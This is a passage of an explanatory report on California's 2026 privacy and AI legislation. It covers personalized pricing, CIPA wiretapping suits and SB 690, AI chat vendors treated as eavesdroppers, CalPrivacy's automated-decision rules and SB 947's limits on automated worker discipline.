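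Personalized prices can help many customers and still make customers worse off overall. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, used a pricing experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter to calculate prices for different customers. Personalization raised expected profits by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers benefited, but those who paid more lost more in total than the others gained. The retailers could therefore be right about who gets discounts but wrong about the total effect. ZipRecruiter's customers were employers buying a service, so the figures may not apply to families buying groceries.

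### Why the Assembly did not vote

The Senate passed AB 2564 by 22–14 on August 31, but the bill died that night without a concurrence vote in the Assembly. After the Senate vote, some outlets incorrectly reported that the Legislature had passed it.

The bill's official history gives no reason. Consumer Watchdog's explanation is that Assembly members feared for small businesses, which is compatible with Gizmodo's report that the bill missed the deadline. The bill had won 42 votes in the Assembly in May and needed 41 again, so losing two supporters would have defeated it. Leaders had reason to avoid a vote they might lose, with retailers warning about discounts and only hours left. This is an inference from the vote count, since no public record shows how members would have voted on August 31.

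The next session starts on December 7, 2026, and Newsom leaves office in early January, so a different governor will decide on any new bill. The retailers' association said it hoped to begin "with the areas where there is genuine agreement", meaning unfairly high prices. Lawmakers would still have to decide which discounts to allow.

### Rules that still apply to prices

The CCPA's compatibility rule also applies to retailers that set prices from personal data. A store may break the rule if it collects an address to deliver a parcel and then uses that address to charge people in the neighborhood more. In January 2026 the Attorney General began asking retail, grocery and hotel companies how they use personal data in pricing, partly to check whether they follow the rule.

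Customers can also limit what a store knows about them by opting out of sales of their data between companies and, from January 2027, by having the store delete data it bought about them. The store may not raise their prices to punish them for doing so. These steps don't stop the store from using what it learns from their own visits and purchases to set prices, if its notice covers that use.

California's civil rights law separately bars businesses from charging people more because of traits such as race, religion or disability. An algorithm that used one of these traits directly would be easy to challenge, but one that used neighborhood or shopping habits and charged one racial group more as a result would be harder, because plaintiffs generally have to prove intentional discrimination.

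The state's newest pricing law, AB 325, extends state antitrust law to pricing software. It was the only one of six algorithmic pricing bills considered in 2025 that Newsom signed, according to CalMatters (2025). The law can apply when competitors use shared software to coordinate their prices, or when a company pressures others to adopt the prices its software recommends. It does not address a store that acts alone and charges one customer more because of her browsing history.

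## Who can still sue over website tracking and AI chat tools?

People can still sue under CIPA, California's wiretapping law, when an outside company secretly intercepts their messages, searches or calls. Most suits over AI chat tools make this claim. Under SB 690, starting January 1, 2027, only the Attorney General can bring claims over website and app software that records just "addressing" data, such as a visitor's IP address.

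### How a telephone law reached the web

CIPA makes it a crime to tap, eavesdrop on or record private communications without everyone's consent. An injured person can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, without having to prove actual damages. If a court counts each of 10,000 website visits as a violation, the total is $50 million.

The 1967 law concerned telephones, but its terms were broad, and the California Supreme Court has told courts to interpret it in favor of privacy. Plaintiffs apply it to websites because a visit often involves companies that the visitor never sees. A store's page may contain a tracking pixel, an invisible image or piece of code from a company such as Meta. When the page loads, the visitor's browser sends data to Meta as well as to the store. An advertising company may also auction the page's ad space as it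 loads, sending details about the visitor to hundreds of bidders, including those that lose.

### Intercepting what people communicate

Section 631 of the Penal Code prohibits reading, or trying to read, the contents of a communication in transit without consent. A store is a party to its customers' messages, so it does not eavesdrop by receiving them. But section 631 also covers anyone who helps an eavesdropper. Plaintiffs therefore argue that a tracking company intercepted the messages and that the store helped by installing the company's code.

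Courts generally treat search terms as the contents of a communication, but not IP addresses or a person's location, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In a case about Meta's pixel on hospital websites, a court also treated page addresses containing words like "colitis" as contents, because they showed what patients were reading about.

The "in transit" requirement can defeat a claim even when the data is sensitive. In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Eating Recovery Center, a treatment provider that used the pixel, because the evidence showed that Meta had not tried to read a patient's communications while they were in transit. Chhabria called CIPA's language "a total mess" and urged the Legislature to start again.

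Section 632 prohibits eavesdropping on or recording a confidential communication without everyone's consent. Courts presume that internet messages are not confidential, partly because recipients can easily save and forward them. A company's promises to keep information private can overcome that presumption. The period-tracking app Flo promised to keep users' health information private but passed it on through Meta's software, and a jury found Meta liable under section 632.

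### Recording where messages go

A pen register originally recorded the numbers dialed from a telephone, but not the conversation. A "trap and trace" device recorded the numbers of incoming calls. In 2015 California passed AB 929, mainly to set rules for police seeking court orders to use these devices. One provision, section 638.51, prohibits "any person" from using them without a court order, with some exceptions. The bill defined a pen register as any "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", though legislators did not discuss websites. They also put the provision in the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), so private plaintiffs could seek $5,000 for a violation.

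In 2023 a federal court decided in *Greenley v. Kochava* that software could be a pen register. The plaintiff alleged that Kochava, a data broker, had secretly collected phone users' locations through code in other companies' apps. Other plaintiffs soon used the same reasoning against ordinary websites. Every visit to a website transmits an IP address, and a pen register claim did not require plaintiffs to prove that anyone had read the contents of a message or that the message was confidential. Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026) identifies having less to prove as the reason plaintiffs preferred section 638.51.

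Federal judges in California have let nearly all of these claims proceed, while state trial judges have mostly dismissed them. On June 26, 2026, a federal judge approved a $3.85 million class settlement with the *Los Angeles Times*. Three weeks earlier, a state court had dismissed a nearly identical claim, according to Spencer Fane's *CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits*.

In an August 2026 tentative ruling in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*, the California Court of Appeal read the definition of a pen register to cover internet communications, but only if the software records where a communication is going. A visitor's IP address shows where a communication came from, so recording it would not be enough. If the court keeps this view and others follow it, the simplest pen register claims, including any that the Attorney General brings, will fail regardless of SB 690.

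### The businesses' case against mass claims

The Alliance for Legal Fairness, the business-backed group that sponsored SB 690, told legislators that lawsuits had grown from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 by mid-2026. *Wiretapping change sparks big privacy fight in the Golden State* (Johnson, 2026) presents these as pen register suits, while Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026) describes the 4,000 as CIPA suits of all kinds, many of which include a pen register claim. The Assembly committee believed pen register claims made up most of the recent surge, but Sourcepoint attributes more suits to section 631. Many suits plead both, which may explain part of the disagreement.

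In addition to the lawsuits, the alliance says, tens of thousands more organizations have received letters demanding money. In one of its examples, a one-lawyer firm in Los Angeles targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer, and neither lawyer was a customer of any of the companies. A plumber with a good defense may still pay after receiving such a letter, because settling for a few thousand dollars costs less than fighting a lawsuit.

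The alliance also cited an analysis of 64 class actions over healthcare data, in which attorneys' fees averaged more than $2 million per case and class members received an average of $17.67. That is a fair criticism of how class actions distribute money, but weak evidence that the claims were unjustified, since tracking on health websites can expose very private information. The plumbing example is better evidence of abuse because the claims did not begin with a customer complaint.

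Businesses also argued that the CCPA should govern web tracking. The CCPA generally lets companies collect data until someone opts out, while plaintiffs read CIPA to require consent first. But the CCPA provides that if it conflicts with another law, the more protective one prevails. It also exempts many of the small businesses that SB 690's supporters said they wanted to help, so it could not have replaced CIPA for those businesses.

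### Which claims SB 690 ends

SB 690 adds one rule to section 637.2, the part of CIPA that lets people sue. Under the enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, only the Attorney General can bring a claim under that section if it meets three conditions:

- it alleges a violation of section 638.51;
- the defendant is a "private actor";
- the conduct occurred on a website, online application or mobile application.

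Newsom said in his signing message that he wanted to protect small businesses, but the law has no size limit (Rijo, 2026, *Newsom bans one kind of private web tracking lawsuit*), so a national retailer gets the same protection as a bakery. The new rule does not protect public agencies because they are not private actors, even though the sponsor had listed the Los Angeles transit agency among the victims of these suits.

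SB 690 does not make the tracking legal. The Attorney General can seek the same $5,000 per violation and, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026), can still bring criminal cases. The sponsor told legislators that the Attorney General had never enforced CIPA against online activity. A private plaintiff might instead sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but would have to show lost money or property and could not collect the $5,000.

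The new rule also applies to pending claims if the plaintiff filed the suit no more than two years before the law's "operative date". The bill does not define that date, but the Assembly committee's analysis gives it as January 1, 2027, so the two-year period starts on January 1, 2025.

| Situation on January 1, 2027 | What happens to a private pen register claim covered by SB 690 |
|---|---|
| Suit filed in December 2024 and still pending | It continues |
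| Suit filed in April 2026 and still pending | It ends, but other claims in the suit continue |
| Suit filed in December 2026 | It ends within weeks of filing |
| Final judgment or completed settlement | SB 690 does not reopen it |
| Demand letter, but no suit | The sender can no longer file the claim |

The rule oddly lets a suit filed in December 2024 continue, while an identical one filed a month later loses its pen register claim. Demand letters are not pending claims, as Spencer Fane notes, but they lose most of their force because no private pen register suit can follow.

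Goodwin expects some defendants to ask courts to pause cases until January and plaintiffs to challenge the retroactive rule. California courts have generally allowed the Legislature to abolish purely statutory claims at any time before final judgment, so a challenge would be difficult. If a court struck down the retroactive rule, SB 690's severability clause would keep the ban on new private suits in force.

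### A suit with both claims

In April 2026, three people sued the retailer Ace Hardware. They alleged that Google Analytics and a pixel from the marketing company Bazaarvoice kept running on its website after visitors had refused non-essential tracking, according to PPC Land's *California lawmakers pass SB 690 cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits*. Their complaint included claims under sections 631 and 638.51.

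If the case is still pending on January 1, SB 690 will end the pen register claim, because Ace is a private company, the alleged tracking happened on its website, and the plaintiffs sued within the two-year period. Proving that the trackers recorded their IP addresses would not change this, since the bill removes the plaintiffs' right to sue over that.

The section 631 claim can continue, but it requires different evidence. Suppose a shopper refused tracking and then searched the site for "rat poison". If the trackers sent only her IP address and phone type, her interception claim would probably fail. If they sent the words "rat poison" to Google while her search was in transit, her claim would be much stronger, since courts have treated search terms as contents. She would also have to show that Google read or tried to read the message for itself, and that Ace helped. Her refusal would make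 it hard for Ace to argue that she had consented.

Section 631 allows the same $5,000 per violation, so a shopper who proves interception may recover as much as she could have with both claims. Businesses gain the most when the trackers collected only addressing data.

### From a broad exemption to one claim

The 2025 version of SB 690 would have ended the shopper's interception claim too if the tracking served a "commercial business purpose". *California Senate Bill SB690* (California Legislature, 2025) would have amended sections 631, 632, 632.7, 637.2 and 638.50. Its definition of a commercial business purpose covered most of what companies do with data, because it included processing personal information either to further a business purpose recognized by the CCPA or in a way consumers could opt out of under the CCPA.

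After the Senate passed that version, the bill stalled in the Assembly. Privacy and consumer groups thought the exemption was too broad, and Jones Day reports that labor leaders and advocates for domestic violence victims worried about losing public enforcement as well. JD Supra's *CIPA Reform in 2026* says the bill's author, Senator Anna Caballero, and its main sponsor paused it themselves because of the opposition.

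In July 2026, the Assembly committee found a more basic problem with the bill. The exemption applied beyond websites and removed both criminal and civil liability, so a company with a commercial reason could have secretly recorded confidential phone calls. The right to opt out would have been little help, since people cannot opt out of a recording they do not know about.

Caballero agreed to replace the exemption with the pen register rule. The alliance had argued that sections 631 and 632 needed reform too, so it got much less than it had asked for. The committee also suggested adding an urgency clause so businesses would get relief sooner, but the final bill doesn't include one.

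The change matters for AI because a business could have argued that transcribing customers' calls, or analyzing their chats to improve a product, was a commercial business purpose. Opponents warned that companies could spy on people to train AI. Under the enacted law, people can still bring the usual claims against those practices.

### When an AI vendor counts as an eavesdropper

Businesses often buy AI chat and call tools from another company. A customer who thinks she is talking only to a restaurant may also be sending her words to the company that runs its ordering system. Under section 631, the main question is whether that vendor counts as a separate listener or as part of the restaurant's equipment.

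Courts have used two tests, which *Eavesdropping by Algorithm* describes:

- Under the **extension test**, a vendor that only serves its client is an extension of the client, much like a tape recorder that the client owns.
- Under the **capability test**, a vendor is a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, such as training its AI, even if it has not done so.

In February 2025, a federal court applied the capability test in *Ambriz v. Google*. The plaintiffs had called businesses, including Verizon and Hulu, that used Google's AI to support their customer service lines. Google argued that it only supplied a tool and did not train its models on the calls. The court let the case proceed, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

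In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, decided that August, the customer had stronger facts. Taylor phoned Domino's to order a pizza and said she believed she was speaking to an employee. ConverseNow's AI assistant took the order, and the company allegedly recorded her name, address and credit card details and used such calls to improve its own AI. Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test and let claims under both sections 631 and 632 proceed, as Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports.

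*Extra Large PII-zza* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025) says that Domino's could have taped the call itself because it was a party to the conversation. That is right under section 631, but section 632 requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, even when a participant makes the recording.

A third case concerns Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. The plaintiffs allege that the company did not get consent from everyone present. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping claims proceed but dismissed the computer-hacking claims, according to *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (MLex, 2026). Lee also found that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026). So whether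 a meeting was private can depend on who attended and what they discussed.

In all three cases, the judges ruled on requests to dismiss, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The companies may still win once both sides present evidence, as Eating Recovery Center did. But an AI tool that transcribes a call live fits the words "in transit" better than one that analyzes a stored recording the next day.

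The capability test is the weakest part of these rulings. Section 631 punishes people who read messages or try to, while almost any vendor that handles a conversation has the technical ability to misuse it. But customers usually cannot find out what a vendor does with their calls until they have sued and obtained its records, so requiring proof of actual use at the start would defeat many valid claims. Requiring that proof later in the case would be a sensible compromise.

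Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that routine tracking of a website visitor caused no such injury when the software captured nothing embarrassing or private. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that the same reasoning could defeat suits based only on what an AI vendor might do with a call. A year later, Judge Lee found it plausible that recording, transcribing and retaining private conversations without consent caused an injury. The two rulings are compatible, because a private conversation reveals much more than clicks on a shopping site. Plaintiffs who cannot meet the federal requirement may still be able to sue in state court.

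These cases involve outside vendors. If someone types a question into an AI company's own chatbot, the company is a party to the conversation and normally cannot violate section 631 by reading the question. An outside vendor could violate it if its advertising tracker copied the question.

### The case against the bill

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the 2025 version the "Corporate Coverup Act" and helped stop it that year. The 2026 amendments removed the exemption that EFF had mainly attacked, but EFF still asked Newsom to veto the bill. Hayley Tsukayama, EFF's director of state affairs, told Johnson that the bill "never should have been signed". The American Civil Liberties Union and most major labor unions in the state also opposed it. Privacy groups argued that the bill would make it easier for companies to track people and sell their data, and harder for individuals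 to sue those companies.

The Assembly committee replied that people could still challenge secret surveillance under other laws. That is a good answer when a tracker captures searches or messages, but a weaker one when it collects location data. In the Kochava case, the court noted that courts do not treat a person's location as the contents of a communication, so section 631 is a poor fit, but the plaintiff could proceed on the pen register claim. SB 690 takes that claim away from other people whose phone apps secretly report their location. They may still have claims under privacy or computer-access law, but those can be harder to prove, and not all of them provide a fixed $5,000 in damages.

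People will also depend more on public enforcement. If a website belongs to a company too small for the CCPA and its trackers collect only addressing data, CalPrivacy cannot act under the CCPA and visitors have no pen register claim. That leaves the Attorney General, whose office has limited staff and little reason to pursue a company that small. EFF's objection is therefore strongest for location tracking by apps, while the businesses' case is strongest for IP addresses on ordinary websites. A narrower bill could have treated these two kinds of tracking differently.

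Newsom asked the Legislature to continue its work on CIPA next year, writing that the law contains other old provisions "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants". He did not name them, but Rijo reports that the coalition behind SB 690 says it will seek changes to section 631 next. Chatbot suits rely mainly on that section, as Jones Walker explains, so an exemption like the one proposed in 2025 could end many of these suits.

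## What rights do people have over automated decisions?

From January 1, 2027, Californians will have new rights when a business lets software decide whether they get a loan, a home, a job, a school place or medical care. The business must tell them beforehand and, if they ask, explain the result. In most cases it must also let them opt out or appeal to a person. These rights come from regulations that CalPrivacy wrote under the CCPA, and no 2026 bill extended them to consumers generally. From July 1, 2027, SB 947 will also forbid employers to discipline or dismiss employees by relying on software alone.

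### Which systems and decisions count

CalPrivacy's board adopted the regulations in July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September. They took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*.

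The regulations apply to "automated decisionmaking technology", or ADMT. The CPPA text defines this as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisionmaking, or to "substantially replace" it. Software substantially replaces a human decision when the business acts on its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
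- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

If a loan officer clicks "approve" on whatever the software recommends, the software counts as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). If the officer understands the score, reads the file and can overrule the software, the rules on automated decisions do not apply, even if the officer agrees with the software every time. Spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters count as ADMT only if they replace human decisions.

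The rules apply only when a business uses ADMT for a "significant decision", one that provides or denies:

- financial or lending services, such as loans, bank accounts and installment plans;
- housing;
- education, including admission, diplomas, suspension and expulsion;
- employment or contract work, including hiring, assignments, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination;
- healthcare services.

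The list of covered decisions excludes advertising and does not mention insurance or retail prices. A shopper therefore has none of these rights when a store uses an algorithm to set a personal price. The rights also do not apply when a government agency uses software to cut someone's benefits, because the CCPA covers only businesses.

The version that CalPrivacy formally proposed in November 2024 also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human decision, and some profiling for advertising. Newsom and industry groups urged the agency not to overregulate AI, and it removed every reference to "artificial intelligence", according to StateScoop. One commenter worried that companies would escape the rules by calling their software AI. CalPrivacy replied that the rules cover any technology that fits the definition, including AI. CalPrivacy is right, and the narrower definition of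 ADMT matters far more than the removal of the term "artificial intelligence".

### Opting out or appealing

A business must notify people before it uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) on them, and no later than when it collects the information. The notice must describe the specific decision, the kinds of information that affect the output, and how the business uses that output. It must also explain how to opt out or appeal, and what happens to people who opt out. The business can leave out trade secrets and details that would compromise security.

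People do not have to prove their identity to opt out. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out, and a cookie banner is not enough. If the business has already started using the software on someone who opts out, it must stop within 15 business days and tell its service providers to stop too. It then has to wait 12 months before asking the person to reconsider.

However, a business does not have to offer an opt-out if one of three exceptions applies.

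| Exception | Decisions it covers | What the business must do or show |
|---|---|---|
| Human appeal | Any significant decision | Provide a reviewer who understands the output, considers what the person submits and can overturn the decision |
| Hiring and admission | Hiring, and acceptance into an educational program | Use the software only to assess ability to do the work or the course; the software must work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate |
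| Work and pay | Assigning work and setting pay | Use the software only for those decisions; it must work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate |

Many businesses will probably choose the appeal, because an opt-out requires them to run a second decision process for anyone who asks. An appeal is less useful to people who need an answer quickly. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend that to 90, and by then the apartment a rejected applicant wanted will usually have gone to someone else.

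The other two exceptions can leave people with neither an opt-out nor an appeal. If software rejects a job applicant after measuring only her ability to do the job, she may have no way under these rules to get a person to review her application. The business decides whether its own software works and avoids discrimination, and no outside check is required first. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that separate state civil rights regulations, in effect since October 1, 2025, prohibit discrimination by employers that use automated systems.

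### Getting an explanation

Anyone subject to a significant decision by ADMT can ask the business to explain the decision. The explanation must cover the specific purpose, the outcome, any part a human played, and enough about the software's logic for the person to understand how it processed their information. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that the software gave her a low score mainly because she had changed jobs twice in a year. Trade secrets are exempt. A business that has used ADMT on the same person more than four times in 12 months, as a delivery company might when assigning shifts, can summarize the results.

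People need to know that they can ask about an automated decision. CalPrivacy proposed requiring a separate notice after an unfavorable decision but dropped the idea, according to Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025). A rejected rental applicant may therefore have to remember a notice she clicked through when she applied. Federal law partly fills this gap by requiring lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

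### Risk assessments

Businesses must also weigh the risks of some data processing before they begin it. A business needs a risk assessment if it:

- sells or shares personal information;
- processes sensitive personal information, except for some routine payroll and benefits work;
- uses ADMT for a significant decision;
- uses automated processing to infer things such as ability, health or behavior from systematic observation of employees, contractors, students or applicants;
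- uses automated processing to infer such things from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or a place of worship;
- processes personal information to train certain systems.

The training rule covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for significant decisions, face recognition, emotion recognition, and other technology that verifies identity or profiles people based on their physical characteristics. A company that extracts face templates from customers' photographs to train face recognition software must do an assessment. A developer that trains a hiring tool for other companies must do one too. If the developer then supplies ADMT for significant decisions to other businesses, it must give them the facts they need for their own assessments.

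The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) removed draft language about generative models and deepfakes, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Training a general-purpose chatbot therefore does not require an assessment under this rule unless the developer intends the model for one of the listed uses. Advertising the model for a listed use counts as intent. But a developer whose training data contains sensitive personal information still needs an assessment, because processing that information separately requires one. Publicly available information does not count as sensitive.

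In the assessment, the business must identify its specific purpose, the minimum data it needs, the benefits, the likely harms and any safeguards. "To improve our services" is too vague to count as a purpose. For ADMT, the business must also describe the software's logic and how the business will use the output. Someone with the authority to decide whether to go ahead must review and approve the assessment.

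The stated goal of the risk assessments is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. But the business weighs the risks and benefits itself, and the people whose data it uses have no right to see the report. CalPrivacy receives only summary information, such as the number of assessments and the kinds of data involved, with an executive's sworn statement. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the full report, which the business must provide within 30 days. This gives businesses a reason to be candid, because a report that ignores an obvious risk would look bad in an investigation.

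A business that starts a listed activity now must do the assessment first. For activities that began before 2026 and continue, the deadline is December 31, 2027. Businesses must submit information about all assessments done in 2026 and 2027 by April 1, 2028, and then by each April 1 for the previous year. They must review each assessment at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a change that materially increases the risks.

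### AB 1018 and the rights that did not pass

AB 1018, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have given people more rights than CalPrivacy's regulations do. It covered even software that only assisted a human decision, and it applied to government agencies as well as businesses. Its list of decisions included insurance and access to government benefits, according to the August 28 text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026). Within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, people would have received a written notice describing the software's role. They could then have asked which factors had disproportionately affected the result, and appealed.

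Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan had already postponed the bill once, in September 2025, delaying it for a year to allow more talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, CalMatters reported. Supporter Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity described it as a simple bill that required companies to test their tools for bias and tell people about them, according to the *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) from Bauer-Kahan's office.

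By August 2026, legislators had removed most of the testing requirements from AB 1018. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), from the Orange County Business Council, reports that they cut the detailed impact assessments and outside audits, made several duties depend on an unfavorable outcome, and gave businesses 30 days instead of five to send some notices. The council still opposed the bill because it added another set of duties and a risk of lawsuits. The bill does overlap with CalPrivacy's rules for companies that already have to build notices and appeals by January 2027, but it would have filled a gap for government agencies, which have no such duties under those rules.

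According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, AB 1018 was ready for a Senate floor vote on August 30 but died when it did not pass by the next day's deadline. Newsom signed other bills that protect doctors' freedom to overrule clinical software and require the software's developers to reduce bias. As his office describes them, these bills put duties on the industry but do not let patients opt out or appeal.

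### What SB 947 prohibits

SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", regulates automated decision systems (ADS) at work. The enacted text on GovBuddy defines an ADS as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI. The process must materially affect people and produce "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that someone uses "to assist or replace" human judgment. Because the definition includes tools that only assist human judgment, it covers many that fall outside CalPrivacy's definition of ADMT.

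SB 947 applies to private employers of any size, labor contractors, and state and local government. It covers the University of California only if the regents agree. The law protects employees but not independent contractors. According to the Senate Rules Committee, an earlier version included them. CalPrivacy's regulations cover contract work, so a contract delivery driver may have rights under those rules but none under SB 947.

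Three of the law's bans apply to any use of an ADS. An employer may not use one to:

- violate labor, safety, employment or civil rights laws, or prevent compliance with them;
- infer an employee's protected status, such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation;
- "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights".

The ban on inferring protected status applies even if the employer never acts on the inference. For example, an employer violates it if software guesses from an employee's schedule and breaks that she has a disability.

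The ban on prediction is harder to interpret. The clearest violation would be a company using software to score employees on how likely they are to join a union, then cutting the hours of those with high scores. If the company only compiles the scores, the word "and" in the clause suggests that it has not yet violated it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, call the provision unique and broadly worded. WilmerHale lists "conducting behavioral analyses" among the things the bill would stop employers from doing by ADS alone, but the enacted text has no such rule.

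### "Solely" and "primarily"

The law's main rules cover discipline and termination, but not hiring, pay, promotion or scheduling. How they apply depends on how much the employer relies on the automated decision system.

An employer may not rely **solely** on an ADS for a disciplinary or termination decision. No other US state has such a ban, according to Tobey and colleagues. GovBuddy's summary suggests that an employee can consent to such a decision, but the statute has no consent exception.

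An employer that relies primarily on an automated decision system (ADS) must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as manager evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

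When the employer tells the employee about the decision, it must also give her a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an ADS, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. It must also name a human contact. On request, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the ADS used. The statute sets no deadline for providing this description.

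The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". European courts have faced a similar problem, because EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case brought by drivers whom the company had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court found their role was little more than symbolic. California courts could read "solely" the same way, though they do not have to.

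### Who enforces SB 947

The state Labor Commissioner can investigate complaints, issue citations, order temporary relief and sue. Public prosecutors can also sue. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty, and remedies can include reinstatement, as CDF Labor Law notes. Having to take an employee back may matter more to a large company than the $500 penalty.

Once someone shows that an employer used an ADS in a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees, who rarely have access to the software. But the clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" is probably a leftover, since legislators removed the word elsewhere. An employer could still argue that it has no burden of proof in a layoff or other dismissal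 that isn't disciplinary.

Earlier versions of SB 947 let workers sue for damages themselves. Legislators removed that right in June, according to the bill's versions on CalMatters. Employees may still be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them sue on the state's behalf for many civil penalties in the Labor Code and keep a share. SB 947 is in the Labor Code and does not exclude such suits, but no court has yet considered the question.

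A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly, sets pay and working conditions, and protects employees from "algorithmic management". The law also exempts some aircraft, defense and space work to the extent that federal law or a federal contract requires the automated decision system.

### A warehouse worker flagged for dismissal

In 2019 Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that Amazon's software tracked the productivity of employees at a Baltimore warehouse and generated warnings and terminations. The company had dismissed about 300 people there for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said managers could override the system.

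Suppose a California retailer covered by the CCPA uses similar software in August 2027, when both sets of rules apply, to count how many items each employee scans per hour. One employee's rate falls for three weeks because her scanner is faulty, and the software flags her for dismissal. The result depends on what the manager does.

| What the manager does | SB 947 | CalPrivacy's rules on automated decisions |
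|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the software sends the dismissal letter | Unlawful | Lawful if the retailer gave notice beforehand and offers an opt-out or appeal |
| Approves a list of 40 names in ten minutes without checking any | Unlawful, because nobody corroborated the output | The same, because a click is not human involvement |
| Understands the score, reviews it with other evidence and can refuse | Lawful if the evidence supports dismissal; notice required if the retailer relied primarily on the software | Do not apply, because a human made the decision |

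If the software made the decision to dismiss the employee, CalPrivacy's rules required the retailer to tell her about the software before using it on her. The retailer also had to let her opt out or appeal, because the exception for assigning work does not cover dismissals. After the dismissal, she can ask how the software reached its result. If she appeals, the reviewer must consider what she submits, such as a repair ticket for the scanner.

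SB 947 protects her earlier because it requires the human check before the dismissal. The retailer must also tell her about the software's role, even if she doesn't ask. But the check might miss the fault. SB 947 lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, and the scanner's records will show that she scanned few items. A reviewer who also looked at maintenance records or spoke to her supervisor would be much more likely to find the problem. SB 947 does not require either step, and it does not give her a chance to respond before the dismissal.

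The two sets of rules also overlap awkwardly. If a retailer adds careful human review, its software no longer counts as ADMT, and the employee loses the right to an appeal and an explanation under CalPrivacy's rules. She would still get SB 947's notice and a description of her data if the retailer relied primarily on the software. She could also use the CCPA's general right to get a copy of the data itself. The retailer would still need a risk assessment, because it systematically observes employees to judge their performance.

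An employer that complies with SB 947's notice rules does not have to follow substantially similar notice rules in other state laws, but it must still follow those in CalPrivacy's regulations.

She could also cite California's warehouse quota law. According to the Senate Labor, Public Employment and Retirement Committee, an employer may not punish someone for missing a quota that it never disclosed or that does not leave time for meal and rest breaks. If the software enforced such a quota, the retailer would also violate SB 947's ban on using an ADS to break labor law.

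### From SB 7 to SB 947

SB 947 is Senator Jerry McNerney's second attempt at this law. The Legislature passed his SB 7 in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. McNerney introduced SB 947 on February 2, 2026, according to Crowell's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). The veto of SB 7 became final a month later, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

SB 7 used nearly the same definition of an ADS, which Wilson Turner Kosmo's *September 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) reproduces, but it would have regulated far more of what employers do with one. Employers would have had to give written notice before using an ADS for almost any employment decision, including hiring, pay and scheduling. They would also have had to keep a list of their systems, and could not have relied mainly on customer ratings.

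In his veto message, Newsom agreed that these systems could harm workers but called the bill's restrictions overly broad. He objected that it required notices even from businesses that used harmless tools, and suggested first seeing how well CalPrivacy's new regulations worked. His point about notices had some merit, because employees who receive one for every scheduling program may ignore the one about software that can get them fired.

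SB 947, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a narrower version of SB 7, dropped the notice before use and kept only the one after a decision. Legislators then narrowed it further. The bill first required a notice whenever an automated decision system assisted in a disciplinary decision, but an April amendment limited this to decisions that relied primarily on the system. The last amendments, which LegiScan's *CA SB947* dates to August 21, gave employees a description of their data from the past 12 months instead of a copy and delayed the start to July 2027.

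These changes addressed much of Newsom's objection, but they also removed protection from people affected by automated decisions other than dismissal. When software rejects a job applicant or cuts an employee's hours, SB 947 offers that person little protection.

### The unions' case and the employers' objection

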